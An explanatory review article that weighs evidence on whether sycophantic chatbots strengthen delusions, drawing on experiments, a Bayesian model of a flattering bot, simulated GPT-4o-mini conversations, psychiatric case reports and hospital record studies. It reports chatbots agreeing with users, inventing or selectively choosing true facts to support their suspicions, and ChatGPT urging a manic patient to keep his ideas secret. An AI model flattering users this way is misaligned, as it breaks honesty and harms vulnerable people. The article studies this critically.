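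These experiments compared approval with criticism, so they cannot separate how much approval raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. That is worrying because about a fifth of the replies in psychosis-bench neither challenged nor confirmed the delusion, and Owen might well count those as agreement. Cheng and colleagues also asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly so that opinions had room to change, as they explained in their 2025 preprint. Their results are therefore more relevant to Owen's doubts in March than to his certainty in June.

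### Evidence against a loop in ordinary use

If agreement and belief drove each other upward, people who initially lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to an agreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 participants, who each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

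The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after using it than those who had decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot converged less, but still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

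The likely reason is that even a slanted conversation contained useful information. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts, and accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer. People may also have learned to expect some flattery and allow for it. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

This is the best evidence that ordinary agreement does not automatically entrench what people think, and it covers a far wider range of decisions than the other trials. It is less reassuring about delusions, because a chatbot has plenty of information about investments but none about the wall of Owen's flat. Without the facts that corrected people in the experiment, mostly the slant remains. Participants also became more confident that they had decided well, even as they moved away from their first inclination. Confidence can therefore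 change separately from the direction of a person's views, which is relevant to delusions because conviction is a matter of confidence.

Trials have found mixed evidence on whether people want more agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were 13% more willing to return to the endorsing adviser than to the critical one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like agreement only up to a point.

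A liking for agreement could create a slower loop even if the chatbot's replies never became more supportive. Owen enjoys the conversation, returns more often, hears more agreement and spends less time with people who doubt him. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a possible step, in which time with an agreeing chatbot makes other people seem like harder work. Its five studies included a neutral chatbot with the same tone and style as the agreeing one, so approval was not compared only with criticism.

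No trial of this kind appears to have measured paranoia or proneness to delusions. Participants in the existing trials came from the general public, and the beliefs concerned politics, quarrels and money, so the effect on patients with psychosis could be larger or smaller.

### A bias that grows on its way through a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to showing a loop, because it traces a bias from people to an AI system and back to people. The researchers showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled the sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

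The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When answers are hard to predict, a program scores better by choosing the more common one. The program reproduced a bias of three percentage points when trained on otherwise accurate answers, but after training on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Training may similarly turn raters' mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement.

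Next, 50 new participants judged the faces, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the program's gradually became more biased, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Another 50 people who saw answers from human participants showed no such increase. The difference came partly from the program's more biased answers and partly from the label. People became somewhat more biased when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, or an AI's answers as a human's.

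A later experiment with moving dots compared an algorithm that always erred in one direction with one that made equally large errors at random. Only the biased algorithm left participants with a bias of their own. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* treats this research as empirical evidence for feedback loops. The research is evidence that a machine can exaggerate a human bias and that people can adopt the exaggerated bias without noticing. But the bias passed from one group of people through the program to a different group. The program did not adapt to its users, so a participant's growing bias could not change the answers he or she saw next. A chatbot conversation is a loop only if the user's beliefs affect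 the chatbot's later answers. Participants also had no prior view about the faces, whereas Owen brings his own suspicion to the chatbot.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

No experiment has yet followed the full loop between agreement and belief in real people, so researchers have tried to predict its effects. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user and a bot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes her confidence by exactly the amount that probability theory requires, as in the calculation with the beads. If even she can come to hold a false belief, carelessness is not the whole explanation.

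Each round of conversation has four steps, which can be told with Owen as the user:

1. Owen states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to his conviction. At 30%, he says there is a microphone in 30% of rounds and says there is none in the others.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. One might be whether the clicking stopped when Owen stopped talking, and the other whether the couple avoided him on the stairs.
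3. The bot reports one fact. Some of the time it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. The rest of the time it reports whatever best supports the opinion Owen has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. Owen updates his conviction as though the bot had chosen the fact impartially.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot uses the agreeing strategy in a given round. It ranges from 0, where the bot is always impartial, to 1, where it always agrees. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for several leading models.

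The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. Chandra and colleagues assumed that each fact points to the microphone with probability 3/5 if there is one and 2/5 if there is not. A reply that points to the microphone therefore has this effect:

new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A user who is 50% confident in a belief has odds of 1. One supporting reply raises the odds to 1.5, or 60%, and a second raises them to 2.25, or 69%. A contrary reply divides the odds by 1.5, so only the surplus of supporting replies over contrary ones matters. It takes a surplus of 12 to pass 99%, which raises the odds to about 130 and moves the user from complete uncertainty to near certainty, although each reply is weak evidence. Owen, starting from 30%, would need a surplus of 14.

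The loop enters through the opinion in the first step. If there is no microphone, the chance that the next reply supports one is:

π × conviction + (1 − π) × 2/5

With a bot that agrees half the time, this chance is 35% when Owen's conviction is 30%, 50% when it is 60%, and 65% when it is 90%. The replies therefore tend to bring him back to the truth when his conviction is below 60%, but above that they tend to take him further away, and increasingly so as his conviction grows. A run of unlucky replies early on can determine where he ends up. In the simulated conversations that Chandra and colleagues plotted, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

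### Truthful bots, warned users and random errors

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. Every user began 50% sure of the falsehood, and they counted how many ever became 99% sure. With an impartial bot, very few did. The researchers then limited the agreeing bot to true facts, warned the user that the bot might be sycophantic, or replaced the bot with one that made random errors. The warned user was unsure of π at first and estimated it from the replies while also trying to answer the original question.

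| Bot | User who assumes it is impartial | User warned about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and may invent facts | False certainty rises with π, from near zero to 50% of users at π = 1 | Much rarer, but still above the impartial bot's level for π from 0.1 to 0.5; it declines from 0.6 |
| Agrees but reports only true facts | Rarer than with invented facts, but still rises with π | Above the impartial bot's level from π = 0.2, and more common than with invented facts |
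| Makes errors at random | Rarer than with the agreeing bot that invents facts, at every π above zero | Usually rarer than with that bot, but more common once errors are very frequent (π of 0.8 or more) |

A bot that never lies can still mislead by choosing among true facts. When there is no microphone, each fact still has a 40% chance of pointing to one. With two facts to choose from, the bot can therefore truthfully support Owen's suspicion in 64% of the rounds in which he voices it (1 − (3/5)²). With five facts, it could do so in 92%. Preventing chatbots from making things up would help, but a suspicious person's day usually contains far more than two ambiguous events for a chatbot to choose from.

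A warning works best against the most blatant flattery. A warned user soon notices if every reply agrees with her, so she stops trusting the bot and her confidence in the belief stays near 50%. If the bot agrees less often, it gives her enough real information to keep her trust. A bot that flatters by selecting true facts is also harder to recognise than one that invents them, since it has to contradict her whenever both available facts go against her. In practice, suspecting flattery may not even make users that cautious. Chandra and colleagues mention two men in newspaper reports, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

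The bot that errs at random matters most to the argument about passive media because its mistakes, like those of an unreliable newspaper, are unrelated to what the user has said. At π = 1, neither bot provides any real information. The agreeing bot leaves half of the unwarned users falsely certain, while the same settings imply about 23% for the random bot. Within the model, replies that depend on the user's opinion therefore do more harm than equally frequent random errors, and that dependence accounts for the entire difference.

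For warned users, the advantage reverses when errors are very frequent, and random errors mislead more often than sycophantic ones. A warned user can detect sycophancy because the bot's replies match her opinions, but random errors have no pattern, and she has too little true information to check them against. A thoroughly unreliable newspaper could mislead a cautious reader more often than a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot.

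Many passive media also err in one direction. If Owen read a book containing 14 arguments for hidden microphones and gave each the weight of a reply in the model, his confidence in the microphones would pass 99% without any conversation. A one-sided book can be more persuasive than an agreeing bot, because the bot supports the pipe explanation on days when Owen favours it. But the bot can support any belief, including one nobody has written a book about.

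### How far the model applies to delusions

The ideal user is open to correction, so she does not have a delusion in the clinical sense. If an impartial bot replaced the agreeing one, 12 more replies against her belief than for it would lower her confidence from 99% back to 50%. The model can explain how a person becomes very sure of something false, but not why Owen stayed convinced after seeing the pipe.

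Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong for the user who receives no warning. She gives every reply full weight, whereas healthy people in the quiz experiment by Kaliuzhna and colleagues gave another person's answer less weight than their own. Someone who ignored the bot would be harder to mislead than she is, though also harder to inform. She also has no sister, newspaper or direct view of the wall that could supply contrary evidence the bot did not select.

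The model's assumption about how the user chooses what to say is also doubtful. When his belief is at 30%, the simulated Owen spends most rounds saying that there is no microphone. A frightened man is more likely to bring up the microphone every night and not mention it when he feels calm. With a bot that agrees half the time, 70% of the replies would then support him, however convinced he was. He would become certain faster than the model's user, but without a loop, because the replies would no longer depend on how sure he was. Rapid growth in a belief is therefore poor evidence of a loop.

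### Two copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss a missed lunch

Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop with language models. In each of 300 conversations, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played a chatbot, for ten turns. The user always began by saying that the team hadn't invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied the user's initial level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each combination ten times.

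Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each side's rating predicted the other side's next one, even after the researchers controlled for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient β was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot (p < 0.001 for both).

If these coefficients are in rating points, a chatbot message that was one point more paranoid led to a user message that was about 0.37 points more paranoid. An extra point in the user's message would, through the chatbot's reply, add about 0.17 points (0.450 × 0.374) to the user's next message. Mutual influence therefore does not guarantee runaway growth. Whether paranoia climbs or levels off also depends on how much each side carries over from its own previous message.

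The simulated user's effect on the chatbot is the more informative result, because real chatbots are also language models. Even so, some of the simulated chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia, which commercial products do not. The chatbot's effect on the user shows how GPT-4o-mini continues a story about a suspicious employee, whereas a patient might become bored, take offence, ring a friend or go to bed. Copies of one model also wrote both sides of the conversations and rated them, so a stereotype of paranoia that real patients would not fit may have shaped both the conversations and the ratings. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, describe much of their proposal as speculative and call for controlled tests with people.

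### What would reveal a loop

To detect a loop, researchers would have to change a person's belief slightly and see whether the change grows. They could randomly give half the participants one extra piece of evidence for a harmless belief, so that the two groups began with an average conviction of, say, 40% and 50%. Everyone would then discuss the belief with the same chatbot each day for two weeks and rate their conviction before and after. If the chatbot's agreement strengthens belief but stronger belief doesn't lead the chatbot to agree more, conviction should rise in both groups and the ten-point gap should stay the same or shrink. If there is a loop, the more convinced group would receive more supportive replies, and the gap should widen.

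To test whether the influence runs both ways, researchers could add a comparison condition in which the chatbot agrees just as often overall, but on a preset schedule, regardless of how sure the participant sounds. If the gap widened only when the replies could follow the participant's conviction, a one-way effect of agreement could not explain it. The researchers would have to check the replies as well as the ratings, since people who are surer may also read more into the same words.

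It would be wrong to test for a loop by strengthening a patient's persecutory delusion, but a loop should also strengthen doubt, which researchers could study without that risk. The agreeing bot in the model by Chandra and colleagues supports whatever the user has just said, so it amplifies doubt as readily as suspicion. If Owen began to say that the noise might be the pipe, an agreeable chatbot should support that explanation, and his doubts should grow faster with each conversation. If the chatbot instead kept bringing up the microphone because weeks of earlier replies about it were still in its input, it would be maintaining his old belief rather than amplifying his new doubts.

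## What case reports and patient records show

No experiment of this kind has yet involved patients. Psychiatrists have learned about people who became psychotic while using a chatbot mostly from case reports and hospital notes, and nobody controlled what the chatbot wrote. But in two published cases, psychiatrists read the patient's chat log as well as the medical history, so they could compare the chatbot's replies with the course of the illness.

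### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had worked with language models and understood the technology, but had never used a chatbot.

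One woman began using GPT-4o after an on-call shift left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it some routine questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

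Several hours later Ms A was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared on the third, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. Ms A also started using ChatGPT again, which by then ran on GPT-5 and she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, short of sleep after air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The same antipsychotic worked again, and she left hospital after three days.

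Lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis or mania without a chatbot, and both preceded each of Ms A's admissions. Her relapse makes these causes look more important, because her delusions returned largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept this as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the first log that the chatbot helped to form her delusions, unlike a radio or television in which a patient hears messages.

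In the log, the chatbot supports Ms A's belief as it grows. But the words "supposed to find" suggest that she already saw a special meaning in her brother's death before ChatGPT encouraged her. Accurate corrections in the same conversation did not stop her. The chatbot therefore seems more likely to have strengthened a delusion that was already forming than to have started it.

### A man who thought he could protect Europe

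In August 2026, Østergaard and a psychiatrist who had treated the patient published a case with fewer other possible causes. He was a Dane in his twenties who had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, and neither he nor anyone in his family was known to have been mentally ill before. About three months before he went to hospital, while writing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. He later told a newspaper, "It felt as though it knew me."

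Over about four weeks of intense conversation, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had announced in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged him, connected his thoughts with world events and urged him to keep those thoughts from people who did not understand him.

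On a trip eight weeks before his admission, his family noticed that he was elated, more talkative than usual and sleeping less. He later spent two days walking around the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. When he began contacting leading politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He agreed to be admitted but soon became agitated, and the hospital detained him and sedated him once by injection against his will. He left on the fifth day with a prescription for an antipsychotic that he never took. Three weeks later his delusions had gone, and after seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

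In addition to the strain of his thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. It is also not unusual for a man to have a first manic episode in his twenties, even without a family history. Uploading 200 pages of a diary might have been an early sign of mania rather than a step towards it. The family noticed a change about four weeks after the upload, which fits with the conversations having come first, but mania can build for some time before relatives recognise it.

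His recovery does not settle the question either. He kept using ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs, so any improvement there happened despite the chatbot. It is uncertain how much he had improved by discharge, because he later said he was still psychotic then and had known what to say to be let out.

The man said, "If I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened." Østergaard agrees but acknowledges that nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Both had reasons to find this explanation persuasive, since Østergaard had predicted such cases in 2023 and the man came forward after reading a newspaper article about them. The chat log is better evidence than their opinions because it recorded ChatGPT's replies before the man read the article.

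Drug use complicates some of the other published cases. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, report a patient whose "AI psychosis" occurred alongside a substance-induced psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting influences on a man's deterioration rather than the main cause of his psychosis.

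### Twenty cases from the news

*Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026) collects 20 cases to look for a common pattern. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a conscious AI and romantic attachment. The article proposes a typical course in which a person begins with practical questions, comes to trust the chatbot, and returns more and more often to one theme. Their beliefs then move away from other people's, which the article calls "epistemic drift", until the person acts on them.

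All 20 cases came from media reports. Journalists can obtain long chat logs and interview relatives, but they rarely have a full medical history. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, warns in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that such reports may omit details such as a family history of schizophrenia. Newspapers also favour cases with bad outcomes. A man whose chatbot persuaded him to see a doctor early on is unlikely to become a news story, so the 20 cases cannot show how many people begin to develop delusions but recover.

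Østergaard and his colleague thought the Danish man's experience matched the proposed course perfectly. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the man learned of the phenomenon from an article based on the American press cases. People with very different experiences would have had less reason to recognise themselves in the article and contact the journalist.

### Four roles for a chatbot

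Researchers need to describe what a chatbot did before they can count how often it happens. The computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and Torous proposed the categories researchers now use most in *The Lancet Digital Health*. These distinguish four roles a chatbot can play, and the examples in the table show how Owen's story would have to change to fit each one.

| Role | What the chatbot does | In Owen's case |
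|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in somebody with no previous psychotic illness | He has no suspicions until a conversation about surveillance |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | His conviction rises from 30% to 95% as it supports his account of the clicking |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user over time that encourages risky action | It helps him plan a search of the couple's flat |
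| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | He believes that the chatbot itself is recording him |

Only the catalyst and amplifier roles involve a change in the person's illness. A chatbot can be the object of a delusion, as radio often was, without affecting the illness. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

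A chatbot can make a patient's illness worse without agreeing with his delusions. Torous gives the example of a patient who has been managing his illness well until an all-night romance with a chatbot leads him to sleep less and see fewer people. A video game that kept him up until five in the morning could do some of the same harm. Evidence that a chatbot made someone worse therefore only supports the psychiatric argument about reinforcing delusions if the chatbot's replies strengthened the belief.

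The roles also overlap. Torous classifies Jaswant Singh Chail's messages with Sarai as co-authorship, but another rater could reasonably choose "amplifier" because Chail had planned the attack before he joined Replika.

### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and their colleagues applied the four roles to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they did the study after clinicians there saw more patients with AI-related delusions. Vanderbilt may therefore have had more such patients than a typical hospital, or staff who were quicker to notice them.

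The records covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. According to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then excluded patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients and divided the patients into three groups. The percentages below come from a detailed Russian account of the results, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), and the numbers of first episodes are calculated from those percentages.

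| What the notes described | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis that chatbot use appeared to worsen | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Harmless chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients whose psychosis seemed linked to chatbot use made up 0.013% of everyone in the records, or about one in 7,700. Fifteen of them had used ChatGPT. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one.

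Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 were amplifier cases, in which the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, so at least seven must have been both. A patient can be both if symptoms such as a vague suspicion began before they first saw a doctor. Owen would be such a patient, with an attenuated delusion in March and a first hospital record in June. Torous describes the amplifier role more narrowly, as applying to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so his figures and Vanderbilt's might differ even for the same patients.

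Some patients in a first episode of psychosis may, like Ms A, already have been treated for other conditions. Лищук reports that patients in the three groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

### Conversation compared with an AI theme

Patients who had talked to chatbots were about twice as likely to be in a first episode as the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. This is the closest clinical comparison yet between delusions that are only about AI and delusions that develop in conversation with it. Both groups attended the same hospital in the same years, when AI was constantly in the news. If chatbots only gave delusions a new subject, as radio did, the two groups should have been at about the same stage of illness.

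That difference of 32 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.03), but with 28 patients in each group, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 57 points.

Age could explain much of this association. The patients whose psychosis seemed linked to a chatbot were significantly younger than the others. Young people may be more likely to use chatbots, and first episodes usually occur in early adulthood, so chatbot use and first episodes would tend to occur together even if talking to a chatbot had no effect on delusions. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare patients of the same age, which is hard with 28 in each group.

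How doctors take a history could create the same pattern. They usually interview a new patient at length about recent months, whereas they may ask a man on his tenth admission about his medication. Suppose eight of the 20 patients who had delusions about AI and a history of psychosis had also been discussing their delusions with a chatbot, but nobody had asked. If the raters had known this and moved them to the chatbot group, the difference would have nearly disappeared, with 17 of that group's 36 patients (47%) in a first episode, compared with eight of the 20 left in the other group (40%).

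The patients with harmless use count somewhat against this explanation, because staff recorded their chatbot use too, and only three of the 17 were in a first episode. But staff may have learned about harmless use through casual conversation, such as when a patient tells a nurse he has known for years that he uses a chatbot for recipes, rather than by asking a new patient what he was doing before he fell ill.

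Raters may also find it easier to blame a chatbot when a patient has no earlier episodes. If a woman with 15 years of schizophrenia becomes more convinced of a plot after talking to ChatGPT, her illness is an obvious alternative explanation. That explanation is less obvious for a 22-year-old with no such history. Neither this rating method nor the four categories have been clinically validated.

The study therefore gives some evidence that patients who talk to chatbots about their delusions differ from those whose delusions only mention AI. It did not measure conviction over time, so it cannot show that these conversations caused the difference. Sheffield believes that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences. This fits the idea that a belief held with 30% confidence has more room to strengthen than one held with 95%, but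 wanting answers would also lead these people to use chatbots more.

### How much the notes miss

A smaller study of Danish records had also found rare but recognisable cases. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found these words in the notes of 126 patients.

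Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that 38 patients might have come to harm. The most common possible harm was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in potentially constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Vanderbilt's raters counted only psychosis, so the comparable Danish figure is the 11 patients with delusions, or about 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%.

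These percentages don't show how often chatbots harm patients, because the notes may have missed most of the patients who used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, though hardly any surveys have covered psychiatric patients. If only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, there would have been about 2,700 users, of whom the notes mentioned 126. If 25% had, the notes would have mentioned fewer than one user in a hundred.

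Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the study had found "only the tip of the iceberg", which is very likely true of the number of cases. But harmless use probably went unrecorded even more often, because staff had little reason to write down that a patient had used ChatGPT to plan a holiday. The proportion of recorded users who came to harm, 38 out of 126, is therefore almost certainly higher than the proportion among patients in general.

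The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients disclose that they used a chatbot but not what was said in the conversation. The Danish man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. His psychiatrist read the log only months later, saw how grandiose his beliefs had been, and then settled on a diagnosis of mania. A search of the original notes would have shown that he mentioned ChatGPT, but not that it had encouraged him.

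### Half a million users and no wave of patients

OpenAI's data include conversations that never reach a doctor. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* also gives OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.01%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% was about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

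This number does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300, so if ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, more than 2.5 million of them would have had it. If a fifth of those people showed signs of it in a given week, they would account for the whole estimate. Detection errors also matter when a condition is this rare. A method that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms, most of the total. OpenAI calls the numbers rough, and they predate its retirement of GPT-4o.

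Clinicians differ in how often they report seeing such cases. Torous expected a wave of patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis", but none reached his clinic in Boston, and he considers it very rare for a chatbot to be the catalyst. A psychosis specialist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* had not yet treated anyone whose illness a chatbot had triggered. By contrast, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times report in which a Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California said the same of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated that year after violent felony charges.

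Both experiences are likely if such cases are uncommon and unevenly spread. Vanderbilt's 28 cases arose over 40 months, or about two every three months across a large medical centre, so many doctors there would not have seen one. Colleagues may also send unusual cases to a psychologist known to be interested in them.

### How many cases would coincidence produce?

With so many users, many people will develop psychosis during a period of heavy chatbot use even if chatbots have no effect on them. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 have a first episode of psychosis each year. This is an illustrative figure, since the real one varies by age, place and definition. Among 800 million users there would then be:

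800,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 first episodes a year

If 5% of users talked to a chatbot for hours a day and had the same risk as everyone else, 10,000 of the first episodes of psychosis would occur among them. A newspaper could truthfully report of each case that a person with no history of psychosis lost touch with reality after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. Many of their delusions would also match their conversations, because people talk to a chatbot about whatever is on their minds. Twenty cases from the news, or a few in medical journals, are therefore no evidence of an increase.

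Nielsen and Osler's point that clinics ought to be seeing far more cases is a good argument against a large effect on ordinary users, but not against a moderate effect on the heaviest ones. Suppose, using the same figures, that intense use raises a person's risk by half. The 10,000 first episodes among intense users would become 15,000, a serious harm, but the total for all users would rise by only 2.5%, from 200,000 to 205,000. A clinic that normally sees 200 first episodes a year would see 205. The staff would not notice the increase, because chance alone moves that number by about 14 in a typical year.

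In the detailed cases, coincidence can explain why illness and heavy use occurred together, but not why ChatGPT told the Danish man to keep his ideas secret. Population figures on how often chatbot users become psychotic can't show whether that reply made him worse.

### Did the illness or the conversation come first?

Heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of mental illness. Karthik Sarma, a co-author of the report on Ms A, has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). The showers are a sign of the mania and don't cause it. A person becoming manic sleeps little, has many ideas and wants to talk about them, and a chatbot may be the only thing available to answer in the middle of the night.

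Emerging psychosis could have a similar effect. Before chatbots existed, people in a first episode often searched the internet about their strange perceptions. If the clicking frightened Owen in March, he might have gone from asking a chatbot two questions a week to talking to it every night. His hospital notes in June would describe three months of heavy use followed by psychosis, although the illness had started first.

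Sarma lists two other possibilities. A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would never otherwise have had it, or it might bring on an earlier or more severe illness in someone who was going to fall ill anyway. Either could be true even if illness also increases chatbot use. Owen could have turned to the chatbot because he was already afraid, then become more certain because of its replies. Proof that his symptoms came first would rule out the chatbot as the original cause, but it would not show that the conversations were harmless.

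### The rise after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers connected this with the model's documented sycophancy. The time after the release made up 57% of the study period, so at a constant rate about 16 of the 28 cases would have occurred then.

But chatbot use did not stay constant. Suppose that use among patients rose in a straight line from zero in December 2022, and that the risk per user never changed. The share of all use that came after the release, 17.4 months into a study of 40.5 months, would be:

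1 − (17.4 ÷ 40.5)² = 82%

This predicts 23 cases after GPT-4o's release, and the researchers found 24. The straight line is a simplification, but it shows that growth in use could produce the pattern without any change in how chatbots replied. Staff also became more likely to write about chatbots as the subject entered the news, and Østergaard thinks their greater awareness explains part of the increase in the Danish notes.

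The timing is therefore consistent with harm from GPT-4o but is weak evidence for it. The model's messages are better evidence, including its replies in the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

The easiest improvement would be for hospitals to ask every new psychiatric patient which chatbots they use, how often, and whether they discuss their unusual beliefs with the chatbots. Staff would then record harmless use as reliably as harmful use, and would ask patients with a long history the same questions as those in a first episode. If the difference between Vanderbilt's two groups of 28 came from uneven questioning, it should disappear when all patients are asked the same questions.

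Chat logs could help to establish whether the illness or the chatbot use came first, because every message has a date. Sarma, Pierre and researchers at Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The start of an illness is harder to date, so such a study would need signs of it from outside the conversation, such as missed shifts, texts to relatives or sleep data from a watch. If Owen's texts to his sister began to show suspicion before his chatbot use increased, that would support the view that illness led to the increase. Researchers could also check whether his suspicion grew more after supportive replies from the chatbot than after sceptical ones.

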